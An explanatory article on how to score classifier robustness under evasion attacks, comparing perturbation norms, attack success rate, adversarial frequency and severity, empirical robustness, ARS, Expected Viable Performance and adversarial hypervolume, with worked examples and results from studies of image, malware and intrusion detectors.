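# Robustness scores for classifiers under evasion attack: perturbation size, share of features changed and attack effort

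## What do accuracy and recall miss when someone is trying to evade a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Spam filters, malware scanners and phishing detectors are classifiers, usually with two categories, harmful and harmless. A training algorithm builds them from past cases whose correct labels are known. A preprocessing step first turns each input into a feature vector, a list of numbers $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ in which each entry records one property, such as the number of links in a message or whether a web page asks for a password (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). For images, the features are often the pixel values. Many classifiers then calculate a single score from the vector and label the input harmful if the score is at or above a decision threshold.

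Developers rate a classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs that played no part in training. Each input lands in one of four groups: harmful and caught (a true positive, TP), harmful and missed (a false negative, FN), harmless and passed (a true negative, TN), or harmless and wrongly flagged (a false positive, FP). The two most familiar scores follow from the counts:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

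A third, precision, is $TP/(TP+FP)$, the share of alarms that were justified. These numbers can differ a good deal for the same program. The spam classifier in *Evasion Attacks* (2026) had an accuracy of 98.75%, a precision of 97.06% and a recall of 92.96%. So it misjudged little more than one message in a hundred, and yet seven in every hundred spam messages got through. (The three figures together imply that only about an eighth of the test messages were spam, which is why the missed ones hardly dent the accuracy.)

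Accuracy, precision and recall are measured on inputs that nobody has altered in response to the classifier. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, give this as the reason these metrics offer no suitable guarantee when a classifier faces attackers. A spammer whose message is blocked will edit it and try again, and the test set doesn't show whether the classifier would catch the edited version.

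### Evasion attacks and threat models

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. The changed input is called an adversarial sample (many papers write "adversarial example"). The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training process. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended damage such as blur, rain or transmission errors. Random damage rarely hits a classifier's weakest point, but an attacker searches for it. In an example from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance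 of finding a single failure.

Attackers try to evade classifiers outside the laboratory, often with crude tools. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than run optimisation algorithms.

How robust a classifier is depends on who is attacking it, so a robustness claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a robustness claim either cannot be refuted or has a trivial counterexample, such as replacing the whole input to change the label. On goals, they point out that a malware vendor may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about benign programs disguised as malware. The attacker's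 knowledge can range from white-box access, where they know the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where they can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include the classifier's score or only the final label. Limits on what the attacker can change usually include an attack budget, which caps the size of the change, the number of changes, the queries or the cost.

The attacker's goal determines which of the ordinary scores can change. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025), the attacker alters malicious network packets in a car and leaves benign traffic alone, so the counts of true negatives and false positives stay the same. All the damage appears in recall. Recall under attack is therefore worth reporting, but the recall a developer measured beforehand does not predict it.

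### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical detectors look at the same ten binary features and flag an input when its score is at least 5. Detector A gives one feature a weight of 6 and the other nine 0.5 each. Detector B gives each feature a weight of 1.05. A malicious input has all ten features, and a benign input has none.

Detector A scores the malicious input $6+9\times0.5=10.5$, and detector B scores it $10\times1.05=10.5$. Both score the benign input 0. On a test set of such inputs, both detectors have 100% accuracy and 100% recall.

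Now let an attacker delete features. Against A, removing the heavy feature leaves 4.5, below the threshold, and the input gets through. Against B, five deletions leave 5.25, which still triggers an alarm, and only the sixth brings the score down to 4.2. One detector needs six times as many changes as the other, and nothing in the test results hinted at it. (Nor does unequal accuracy imply unequal resistance: phishing detectors that differ in accuracy can cost the same to evade.)

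Counting deletions is one way to measure a change. Researchers mostly use four, each a distance between the original input $x$ and the adversarial sample $x'$:

$$L_0=\#\{i: x_i\neq x'_i\},\qquad L_1=\sum_i|x_i-x'_i|,$$

$$L_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2},\qquad L_\infty=\max_i|x_i-x'_i|.$$

The $L_0$ distance is the number of features changed, regardless of how much each one changes. It is usually called a norm, though strictly it isn't one, because doubling every change leaves it the same. The $L_1$ norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest single change. If an attacker lowers one feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the four values are 2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

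To see why the choice matters, suppose that the ten features can take any value from 0 to 1, so the attacker can turn a feature down without deleting it. To evade the classifier, the attacker must lower the score by more than 5.5. The table below shows the minimal perturbation, meaning the smallest change that makes the classifier err on this input. In every row except the first, the attacker must slightly exceed the figure given.

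| Distance | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 1 | 6 |
| $L_1$ | 0.92 | 5.24 |
| $L_2$ | 0.89 | 1.66 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Detector B is nearly six times as robust as A by $L_1$, not quite twice as robust by $L_2$, and equally robust by $L_\infty$. The $L_\infty$ scores are equal because an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget can lower every feature by the same amount at once, and the effect of that depends only on the sum of the weights, which is 10.5 for both detectors. $L_\infty$ is even less useful when features are strictly binary, because every change has size 1. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest studying $L_0$ more closely than $L_\infty$ for binary features.

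For two weighted sums, a pencil is enough to find the minimal perturbation. For a neural network researchers need a search procedure, and the common one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a test of robustness. It needs a loss function $L$, which is large when the network's output is far from the true label $y$, and the gradient of that loss, which gives for each feature the direction in which a small nudge increases it. Starting from a random point within the budget around $x$, the attack repeats the step

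$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\alpha$ is the step size. Every feature moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that hurts, and the projection $\Pi$ then pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one big step of this kind, and PGD takes many small ones. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, from which they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That is evidence, and good evidence, but a failed PGD run is still no proof that an adversarial sample doesn't exist.

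### Attack success rate and adversarial accuracy

Once there is an attack to run, the obvious repair to accuracy is to measure it again afterwards. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define the quantities with some care. They attack only the inputs that the classifier got right to begin with. The attack success rate is the share of those that it gets wrong after the attack. Adversarial accuracy is the share of the whole test set that was right before and is still right after. It follows that

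$$\text{adversarial accuracy}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}).$$

If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly and the attack flips 300 of these, the attack success rate is 33% (300 of 900) and the adversarial accuracy is 60% (600 of 1,000). *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same relation to calculate the success rate.

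Adversarial accuracy depends on both a classifier's accuracy before an attack and the share of its correct answers lost under attack. A classifier with 95% accuracy that loses 40% of its correct answers ends up at 57%, and so does one with 60% accuracy that loses only 5%, even though the first is much easier to evade. Papers also use different denominators. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides the number of successful adversarial samples by all the malware files submitted to the classifier, so its evasion rate is comparable with an attack success rate only if the classifier detected all those files before the attack.

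Calzavara and colleagues use the term "robustness" for a stricter version of adversarial accuracy, which counts an input only if the classifier is right about the original and about every possible altered version within the budget. An actual attack tries only some of those alterations, so the adversarial accuracy it produces can overstate robustness but never understate it.

### The tree-ensemble study of 2015

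Detectors A and B are made up, but an early experiment showed the same separation of accuracy from robustness in classifiers that people really used. The experiment remains useful because the distances for most of the models were calculated exactly. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016; first circulated in 2015) focuses on tree ensembles. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 12 is below 0.3, and outputs a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. PGD doesn't work against such a model because the model's score changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

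Their task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in images of 784 grey-scale pixels, with 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing. They trained seven ordinary models and one hardened one, then picked 100 test images that all the models classified correctly, so the models did not differ in accuracy on them. For each image and each model, they looked for the nearest image that the model would label differently, measuring distance by $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ in turn.

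For five of the models, they could use an optimisation solver that runs until it has shown that no nearer adversarial sample exists, within a small numerical tolerance, so those distances are optimal. For the neural network and the support vector machine (a classifier that scores an input by its similarity to selected training cases), they used projected gradient descent, with a feature-by-feature search for $L_0$. The distances found this way are upper bounds on the minimal perturbation.

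| Model | Test error | Evasion distances |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, $L_1$-regularised | 1.5% | optimal |
| Logistic regression, $L_2$-regularised | 1.5% | optimal |
| Boosted trees | 0.25% | optimal |
| Random forest | 0.20% | optimal |
| Convex polytope machine (two groups of linear classifiers) | 0.20% | optimal |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | best-effort |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | best-effort |
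| Hardened boosted trees | 0.20% | best-effort |

On 1,990 images, error rates of 0.20% and 0.25% differ by one mistake. The two ordinary tree ensembles, the boosted trees and the random forest, were as accurate as any model in the table. But they ranked at the bottom for robustness under all four distances, below even the plain logistic regressions with their 30 or so mistakes. The support vector machine seemed the hardest of the ordinary models to evade.

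For that model, the true minimal perturbation may be smaller than the one the search found. The same caution applies to the tree ensembles' last place. Their distances are exact, as are those for the logistic regressions and the polytope machine, but the distances for the neural network and the support vector machine are only upper bounds. A better attack on those two could in principle narrow the gap between them and the tree ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues also tuned every model directly on the test images, so the error rates are all somewhat too low, though presumably by a similar amount for each model.

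The logistic regression results also bear on detectors A and B. The models had equal test error, but the $L_1$-regularised one was markedly easier to evade. $L_1$ regularisation is a training penalty that drives most weights to zero and leaves a few large ones. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute the model's brittleness, a fault detector A shares, to this concentration of weight, because a small change to a heavily weighted pixel shifts the output a long way.

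The other result concerns the hardened model. At each of 1,000 training rounds, they added altered copies of the training images with up to 28 pixels changed in each, for a total of more than 11 million adversarial samples. The solver was still searching for the smallest evasion of this model after a day, so they reported the smallest one found in an hour. Test error fell slightly, and under $L_0$ the hardened trees were more robust than every other model. Under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, however, they were significantly less robust than the ordinary boosted trees. This second finding holds even though the hardened model's scores are only upper bounds. If the smallest evasion found against the hardened trees is already smaller than the proven minimum for the ordinary ones, a better search could only widen the difference.

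This result is too old to settle how robust tree ensembles are, and it covers only one task with two digits. Researchers have since designed tree ensembles to be robust. For example, Calzavara and colleagues train boosted ensembles in which different trees use widely separated thresholds for the same feature. They can check the robustness of these ensembles against $L_\infty$ changes in polynomial time, whereas the problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles in general.

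### Why adversarial accuracy at one budget falls short

Most evaluations fix a perturbation budget, run an attack such as PGD and report adversarial accuracy, without calculating minimal perturbations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls such attacks fixed-budget, as opposed to minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that evades the classifier.

In the earlier example of the binary detectors, an attacker can evade detector A with one deletion but needs six to evade detector B. If the attacker is allowed five deletions, A misses the malicious input and B catches it, so B looks invulnerable even though one more deletion would have beaten it. If the attacker is allowed six, both detectors miss the input and have the same adversarial accuracy, because each failure counts once whether the attacker needed one deletion or all six.

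The same thing happens with real models. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested an image classifier on photographs of vegetable seeds and recorded the smallest distortion (mean squared change per pixel value) at which 90% of the attacks succeeded. At a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, this was $1.74\times10^{-6}$ for the standard model and $4.54\times10^{-6}$ for a version trained on adversarial samples, so the extra training raised the required distortion by a factor of 2.6. Somebody who tested both models only at a fixed budget of $10^{-5}$ might well miss this improvement, because at least nine in ten attacks would succeed against each.

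Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, up to a budget at which the attack succeeds on every sample. With a minimum-norm attack, the full curve takes almost no extra computation because it only requires sorting the distances. If there is room for only one number, they prefer the mean or median distance to the adversarial samples. ARS is a similar score that averages the closest half of these distances.

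Even the full curve leaves out attack effort, the work needed to find the change. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* reports the average number of queries per successful evasion next to the evasion rate for this reason. Effort also need not be proportional to distance. A black-box attacker who knows none of the weights might delete the ten features one at a time in random order, checking the label after each deletion. This attacker always evades detector B at the sixth check. Evading detector A requires deleting the heavy feature, which can happen anywhere from the first check to the tenth and takes 5.5 checks on average. B is therefore about as hard to evade as A for this attacker, though it is six times as hard for one with full knowledge.

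## How is the size of a perturbation turned into a score?

Each input has its own minimal perturbation. For the malicious input in the earlier example, the straight-line distance was 0.89 for detector A and 1.66 for detector B. A real test set holds thousands of inputs, and an attack may fail on some of them. To score the whole classifier, researchers need one rule for combining the distances into a single number and another for handling the failures. The rules in use can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

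### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, write $\rho(f,x)$ for the minimal perturbation of classifier $f$ at input $x$, measured in $L_\infty$. They then fix a budget $\epsilon$ and calculate two statistics:

$$\text{frequency}=\Pr\big[\rho(f,x)\le\epsilon\big],\qquad \text{severity}=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(f,x)\;\big|\;\rho(f,x)\le\epsilon\big].$$

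Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs that have an adversarial sample within the budget. Adversarial severity is the mean distance to that sample, over those inputs only. A higher frequency is worse, but so is a lower severity, because the adversarial samples are then closer to the inputs. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as more important and use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies.

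Frequency and severity can disagree because severity is averaged only over the images that can be attacked within the budget, and that group can change. For example, with a budget of 20, four images with minimal perturbations of 5, 10, 15 and 18 give a frequency of 100% and a severity of 12. If retraining raises the last image's minimal perturbation from 18 to 25 and leaves the others unchanged, frequency drops to 75%, which is an improvement. But severity drops to 10, which counts as a deterioration even though no image has become easier to attack.

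Something like this may have happened in their own experiment. They trained LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, for two further rounds on adversarial samples, with a budget of 20 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Frequency fell from 7.15% to 5.03%, and severity from 12.4 to 11.7. On a test set of 10,000 images, the group therefore shrank from 715 images to 503. If the 212 images that left had a mean distance of about 14 and the other 503 kept the same distances, severity would have fallen by this amount. The published averages are compatible with a network that got no worse on any image, though they don't prove that this happened. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, further training of a larger network improved both statistics. Frequency fell from 61.5% to 59.6% and severity rose from 2.82 to 3.88, but an attacker could still fool the network on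 three images in five.

Severity also has a second definition. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, describe it as the expected minimal distance over all inputs, with no budget, and credit this definition to Bastani and colleagues. In the example with four images, this version rises from 12 to 13.75 after retraining, while the original version falls from 12 to 10. Anyone comparing severity figures from different papers should check which definition each paper uses.

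Both statistics require calculating $\rho$, which is usually intractable for a neural network. Bastani and colleagues therefore search only the region around $x$ in which the network behaves as a linear function. Many networks consist of such linear pieces, and within one piece a standard linear-programming solver can find the nearest input with a given other label. To save time, they try only the network's second choice of label. The result is an upper bound on the true distance, so the estimated frequency can be too low but not too high. The size of the error depends on the search method. For the original LeNet, an older method gave a frequency of 1.32%, while Bastani and colleagues' method gave 7.15%.

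The error in severity can go either way. A weak search overstates the distances of the samples it finds, which raises severity. It also misses some samples, which lowers severity if they are far away and raises it if they are close. For the original LeNet, the older method gave a severity of 11.9 and the better one gave 12.4. The fast gradient sign method gives no usable severity figure because every sample it produces lies at exactly distance $\epsilon$.

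### Distance relative to the input

A change of 2 units is large for a faint image and small for a bright one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, therefore divide each minimal perturbation by the norm of the input before averaging over the test set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2},$$

where $\hat r(x)$ is the smallest perturbation that their attack can find. They call this average robustness, and it has since become known as empirical robustness. The malicious input with ten features of 1 has a norm of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, so detector A scores 0.28 on it and detector B 0.52. An attacker must change the input by 28% of its own length in one case and by 52% in the other.

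DeepFool, the attack that supplies the distances, approximates the classifier as linear near the current point, takes the shortest step that would reach the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. For a linear classifier $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ whose label changes at $f(x)=0$, this step is perpendicular to the boundary and has length $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. DeepFool then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to ensure that it crosses the real classifier's boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the attack usually needs fewer than three steps, but they don't claim that it always finds the smallest perturbation.

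They compared the result with what the fast gradient sign method gives when its budget is just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images:

| Network and data | Test error | Score with DeepFool | Score with fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST digits | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 |
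| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet photographs | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet photographs | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 |

On ImageNet, a change of two or three thousandths of the image's norm was enough to cause misclassification. The two ImageNet networks rank differently in robustness depending on the attack used.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the less accurate network of each pair has the higher DeepFool score. This may be partly because the score measures the distance to a change of label, whether or not the original label was right. An image that the network already misclassifies still adds its distance to the average. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust by this measure, since no perturbation can change its output. Adversarial frequency and severity have the same weakness. An evaluator can avoid most of it by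 averaging only over inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

Dividing by the norm also makes the score the same whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, but it makes the score depend on where zero lies. Many preprocessing steps subtract the average from each feature. An ordinary input then lies near zero, so its norm is tiny and its relative distance is large.

Holistic AI's *Metrics*, a documentation page for a software library, changes the formula further. It defines empirical robustness as the mean relative distance over successful attacks only, with a value of 0 if no prediction changes. The difference hardly matters when the attack nearly always succeeds. When the attack can fail, a classifier that resists every attempt scores 0, the same as one fooled by the slightest perturbation. A classifier that resists 99 attacks out of 100 but is fooled by the last at a relative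 distance of 0.01 scores 0.01, while one fooled by all 100 at 0.05 scores 0.05 and appears five times as robust. Scores computed with this formula therefore need to be reported with the attack success rate.

### ARS and the intrusion-detection study

Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, went the other way and gave failed attacks an infinite distance. An ordinary mean would then be infinite after a single failure, so they average only the closest half. For $N$ attacked samples, sort the distances so that $d_{(1)}\le d_{(2)}\le\dots\le d_{(N)}$. The Adversarial Robustness Score is

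$$\text{ARS}=\frac{1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}\sum_{i=1}^{\lceil N/2\rceil} d_{(i)},$$

where the brackets round half of $N$ up to a whole number. Suppose that five attacks end at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 8 and one failure. Half of five, rounded up, is three, so the score is $(1+2+3)/3=2$. The 8 and the failure play no part, and the score would still be 2 if the 8 were 800.

Hartl and colleagues considered the median, which is also robust to failed attacks and outliers, but thought it could misrepresent the typical distance when the distances are very uneven. ARS always covers half of the inputs, whatever their distances, so it never falls when an input becomes harder to attack. Severity uses a fixed budget instead, so the share of inputs it covers can change.

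The distances are $L_1$ distances, because in the view of Hartl and colleagues these best reflect the practical differences between network flows. (A flow is a series of packets exchanged between the same two addresses and ports under the same protocol.) To find them, they adapted an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for an altered flow $\tilde X$ that minimises

$$d(X,\tilde X)+\kappa\max\big(Z(\tilde X),\delta\big).$$

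The first term is the distance from the original flow $X$. $Z$ is the classifier's raw output, which is positive when the classifier labels the flow an attack. With $\delta$ set to $-0.2$, the classifier had to be 55% confident that the flow was harmless, which left a margin for the random delays that a real network adds on the way to the victim. $\kappa$ sets the trade-off between staying close to $X$ and evading detection.

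With a low $\kappa$, the attack is quick but fails on difficult flows. Raising $\kappa$ gets more of these flows classified as harmless, but the attack then needs many more steps, each of them smaller. Once a flow passes $\delta$, the second term is constant, and $\kappa$ no longer affects how close to the original the attack can bring it. The search for ARS therefore begins with a small $\kappa$ and attacks all flows of one type. It stops if at least half of them pass as harmless and every flow still classified as malicious has moved at least as far as the largest distance in the closest half. Without the second condition, the average might leave out a flow that would have succeeded later at a shorter distance. If either condition fails, the search raises $\kappa$ and starts again. If too few flows have succeeded after a set number of rounds, for example 100, the score is infinite.

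They used the score on intrusion detectors, which are programs that monitor network traffic for attacks. The detectors were recurrent neural networks, which read a flow one packet at a time and can raise an alarm before the flow ends. The inputs were the port numbers, the protocol, each packet's length and direction, the time since the previous packet and some protocol flags. The data came from two public datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15, each with more than two million flows. Measured per flow, accuracy was 99.7% and recall 99.1% on CIC-IDS-2017, compared with 98.3% and 72.6% on UNSW-NB15.

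An attacker who wants the connection to keep working can't change most of those inputs. Hartl and colleagues allowed changes only to packet length and timing. Packets could only get longer, since a shorter packet carries less information. Gaps between packets could only lengthen, since data can't travel faster than the physical link permits. The attacker could alter only the packets they send, except in botnet and backdoor traffic, where they control both ends.

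Even so, the attack turned about 80% of the attack flows into adversarial samples at distances that Hartl and colleagues considered acceptable. Some types of attack that the detector easily recognised in their original form, such as a denial-of-service attack called SlowHTTPTest, were surprisingly easy to disguise. The two features involved, packet length and timing, had contributed almost nothing to accuracy. In a version of the network trained to cope with missing inputs, leaving out packet length lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and leaving out timing had no measurable effect. A developer who judged features only by their contribution to accuracy would have had little reason to worry about either.

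The simpler of the two defences they tried was to drop packet length and timing from the inputs. This gave complete resistance because the attacker had nothing left to change. The exception was botnets when they dropped the features in only one direction. On CIC-IDS-2017, per-flow accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%. Per-packet accuracy fell from 99.1% to 96.7% when they dropped the features in both directions, so the detector became worse at spotting an attack early.

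The other defence was adversarial training. They added one adversarial flow for each attack flow, labelled it as an attack, and alternated between training the network and updating the adversarial flows. They show the effect on ARS as curves for several attack types in UNSW-NB15, without printing values before and after, so the direction of the result is clear but its size can't be recalculated. The curves rise gradually, and within a small number of training epochs (passes through the training data) the attack could no longer produce a significant number of adversarial samples for most types in either dataset. After 50 epochs, accuracy was essentially unchanged, recall was higher and precision was slightly lower. The same attack was used to produce the training samples and to score the detector, which tends to make a defence look better than it is.

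A classifier can also have an infinite ARS and still miss many attacks. Port scans through a firewall, the second most common type of attack in CIC-IDS-2017, had an infinite ARS even before adversarial training, because the evasion attack never pushed recall below 66%. Up to about a third of the scans could still go undetected.

Hartl and colleagues admit that the 50% cut-off is arbitrary. They defend it because it keeps very large distances out of the average and because an attacker who can disguise most samples has succeeded in any reasonable sense. The first reason holds only if well over half of the attacks succeed. If two of five attacks succeed at a distance of 2.5 each and the other three fail, the score, which is the mean of the three smallest distances, is infinite because the third distance is infinite. If one more attack succeeds, at a distance of 100, the score drops to $(2.5+2.5+100)/3=35$.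 The two smallest distances have not changed, and the distance of 100 accounts for almost all of the new score.

The second reason depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who must get most of a large scan past the detector may well fail against a classifier with an infinite score. An intruder who needs only one connection, and can choose which, will use one of the flows that need a distance of only 2.5. ARS ranks this classifier above one that requires a distance of 100 for every flow, which is plainly the wrong order for such an intruder. Hartl and colleagues recommend reporting the share of successful attacks whenever the score is infinite. Reporting it with a finite score would do no harm either. SARS, a composite score built on the same ideas, includes the success rate.

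### Expected Viable Performance

A score can also be based on the curve that shows performance at each perturbation size. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) start from the premise that nobody would use a classifier whose performance is below some level, so it makes no difference how far below that level it falls. Their example is a program that reads handwritten addresses for a mail service and saves labour only if its error rate is at most 5%.

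Let $a(s,\delta)$ be the performance of system $s$ under perturbations of size $\delta$, and $\tau$ the lowest performance that is still of use. Anything below $\tau$ counts as zero. The score is the area under what remains of the curve:

$$\text{EVP}=\int_0^{D_\tau} a(s,\delta)\,d\delta,$$

where $D_\tau$ is the perturbation size at which performance first falls below $\tau$. The "expected" in the name comes from treating all perturbation sizes up to some large maximum as equally likely. That is a convention more than a description of attackers, who pick the size that suits them.

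The threshold can decide a comparison. Here are two made-up classifiers, with accuracy falling in a straight line between the sizes shown:

| Perturbation size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 96% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Classifier Q | 86% | 78% | 72% | 60% |

If the application needs 85% accuracy, P scores 0.62 and Q only 0.11, because a very small perturbation pushes Q's accuracy below 85%. If 75% is enough, P scores 0.98 and Q scores 1.20.

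McCoppin and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet50 image classifiers on CIFAR. With a threshold above about 95%, the ordinary network had the highest score. Between 85% and 95%, a network trained on adversarial samples with an $L_2$ budget of 0.25 came first, and at lower thresholds the highest-scoring networks were those trained against successively larger perturbations. Training against large perturbations reduces accuracy somewhat against small ones, and the score includes that loss in full but excludes gains below the threshold. Users who can set a threshold from the consequences of errors can use the score to rank the networks, but others will have difficulty ranking them at all.

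For users without a threshold, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default that depends on the number of classes $C$:

$$\tau=\frac1C+0.5\sqrt{\frac1C\Big(1-\frac1C\Big)}.$$

This gives a threshold of 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. The threshold is a fixed statistical distance above random guessing, which implicitly assumes that the classes are about equally common. In security they usually aren't. If an eighth of all messages are spam, a filter that passes everything has an accuracy of 87.5% at every perturbation size, so it never falls below the default threshold of 75% and its area grows without limit. McCoppin and colleagues allow precision, recall or the F1-score (a combination of precision and recall) in place of accuracy, and for a spam filter that choice matters more than the threshold.

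Nor is the area free of trouble once the threshold is fixed. In practice an evaluator measures performance at a series of sizes $\epsilon_0=0,\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N$ and adds up trapezoids:

$$\text{EVP}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(\epsilon_i)+f(\epsilon_{i-1})}{2}\,(\epsilon_i-\epsilon_{i-1}),$$

where $f$ is the performance, set to zero wherever it is below $\tau$. With sizes 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 75%, this formula gives P a score of 1.28 and Q 1.21, the wrong way round. The trapezoid between sizes 1 and 2 credits each classifier with a gentle slope down to zero, and P, which in truth fails soon after size 1, gains the more from it. McCoppin and colleagues recommend steps of at most 0.1 in $L_2$ distance, which means running the attack over the whole test set for every step.

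They present the score as a compromise between two earlier ones. The Accuracy-Robustness Area (ARA) is the area between the performance curve and the level of random guessing, so a classifier gains credit for being slightly better than chance even under attacks that have made it useless. ROBY, a software tool, instead uses a minimum performance and reports the share of a plausible range of perturbations over which the classifier stays above it. The result depends on where the user ends the range, and within the range a classifier that barely exceeds the minimum counts the same as one that exceeds it easily.

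### Adversarial hypervolume

All the scores so far treat a prediction as right or wrong, or as changed or unchanged. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, bring in the classifier's confidence. At each perturbation size $z$, the attack looks for the altered input on which confidence in the true label is lowest. These worst cases form a curve, the adversarial frontier, and the adversarial hypervolume is the area under it up to the budget $\epsilon$:

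$$F(z)=\min_{\|\delta\|=z}\,\text{conf}(x+\delta),\qquad \text{AH}\approx\int_0^{\epsilon}F(z)\,dz.$$

To calculate the hypervolume, they scale the range from 0 to $\epsilon$ to a total width of 1, divide it into $N$ equal steps, and run an attack at each. They then multiply the width of each step by the confidence at its far end and add up the results. If the worst-case confidence for an image is 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at the ends of four steps, its hypervolume is $0.25\times(0.8+0.5+0.2+0)=0.375$. A classifier's score is the mean hypervolume over the test images. Because confidence falls along the frontier, the sum is always somewhat smaller than the true area, but in their tests the error became negligible with more than 10 steps.

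Confidence needs a definition, and the paper has two. In the first version of the paper, Guo and colleagues mainly used a normalised logarithm,

$$\text{conf}=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\log m+\log f_y}{\log m}\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of classes and $f_y$ the probability that the network assigns to the true one. This reaches zero only when $f_y$ is down to $1/m$. So with ten classes, an image to which the network gives 40% for the true label and 50% for a wrong one is misclassified and still contributes 0.60. The revised version of Guo and colleagues defines the score with the margin instead, the probability of the true label minus that of the strongest rival, cut off at zero. The same image then contributes nothing.

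For the first version, Guo and colleagues tested an undefended network and eleven defended ones on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2.5 in $L_2$ and 8/255 in $L_\infty$. With the logarithmic confidence, the undefended network scored 0.21 in $L_2$ and 0.09 in $L_\infty$, while the defended ones scored from 0.73 to 0.87 and from 0.48 to 0.75. The score therefore separates defended from undefended networks, but it ranks the defended ones differently from adversarial accuracy. The network that Guo and colleagues trained with their own method had the highest $L_2$ adversarial accuracy of the defended networks, 88.57%, but only the eighth-highest hypervolume, 0.76. Another had an adversarial accuracy of 77.24% and a hypervolume of 0.86.

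Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for such mismatches. A network may focus on images that are easy to recognise and have low confidence on the rest, or it may have lower confidence on all images, which they think could even be a sign of greater robustness. If a low hypervolume can mean either weakness or lower confidence overall, readers need a second score to interpret it.

A developer can change a network's confidence without changing its decisions. Multiplying the raw outputs by a large constant before the network converts them to probabilities leaves every label and every minimal perturbation the same, but it pushes the confidence of correct predictions towards 1 and so raises the hypervolume. As the constant grows, the score approaches the average adversarial accuracy over the range of budgets, and the extra information from confidence is lost.

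The definition of confidence affects the ranking too. In $L_\infty$, the network from Guo and colleagues ranks tenth of the eleven with the logarithm and eighth with the margin. A user must also choose a norm, a largest perturbation, a number of steps and an attack. The largest perturbation needs the most thought because, if it is set high, the values for all but the strongest classifiers are zero over much of the range.

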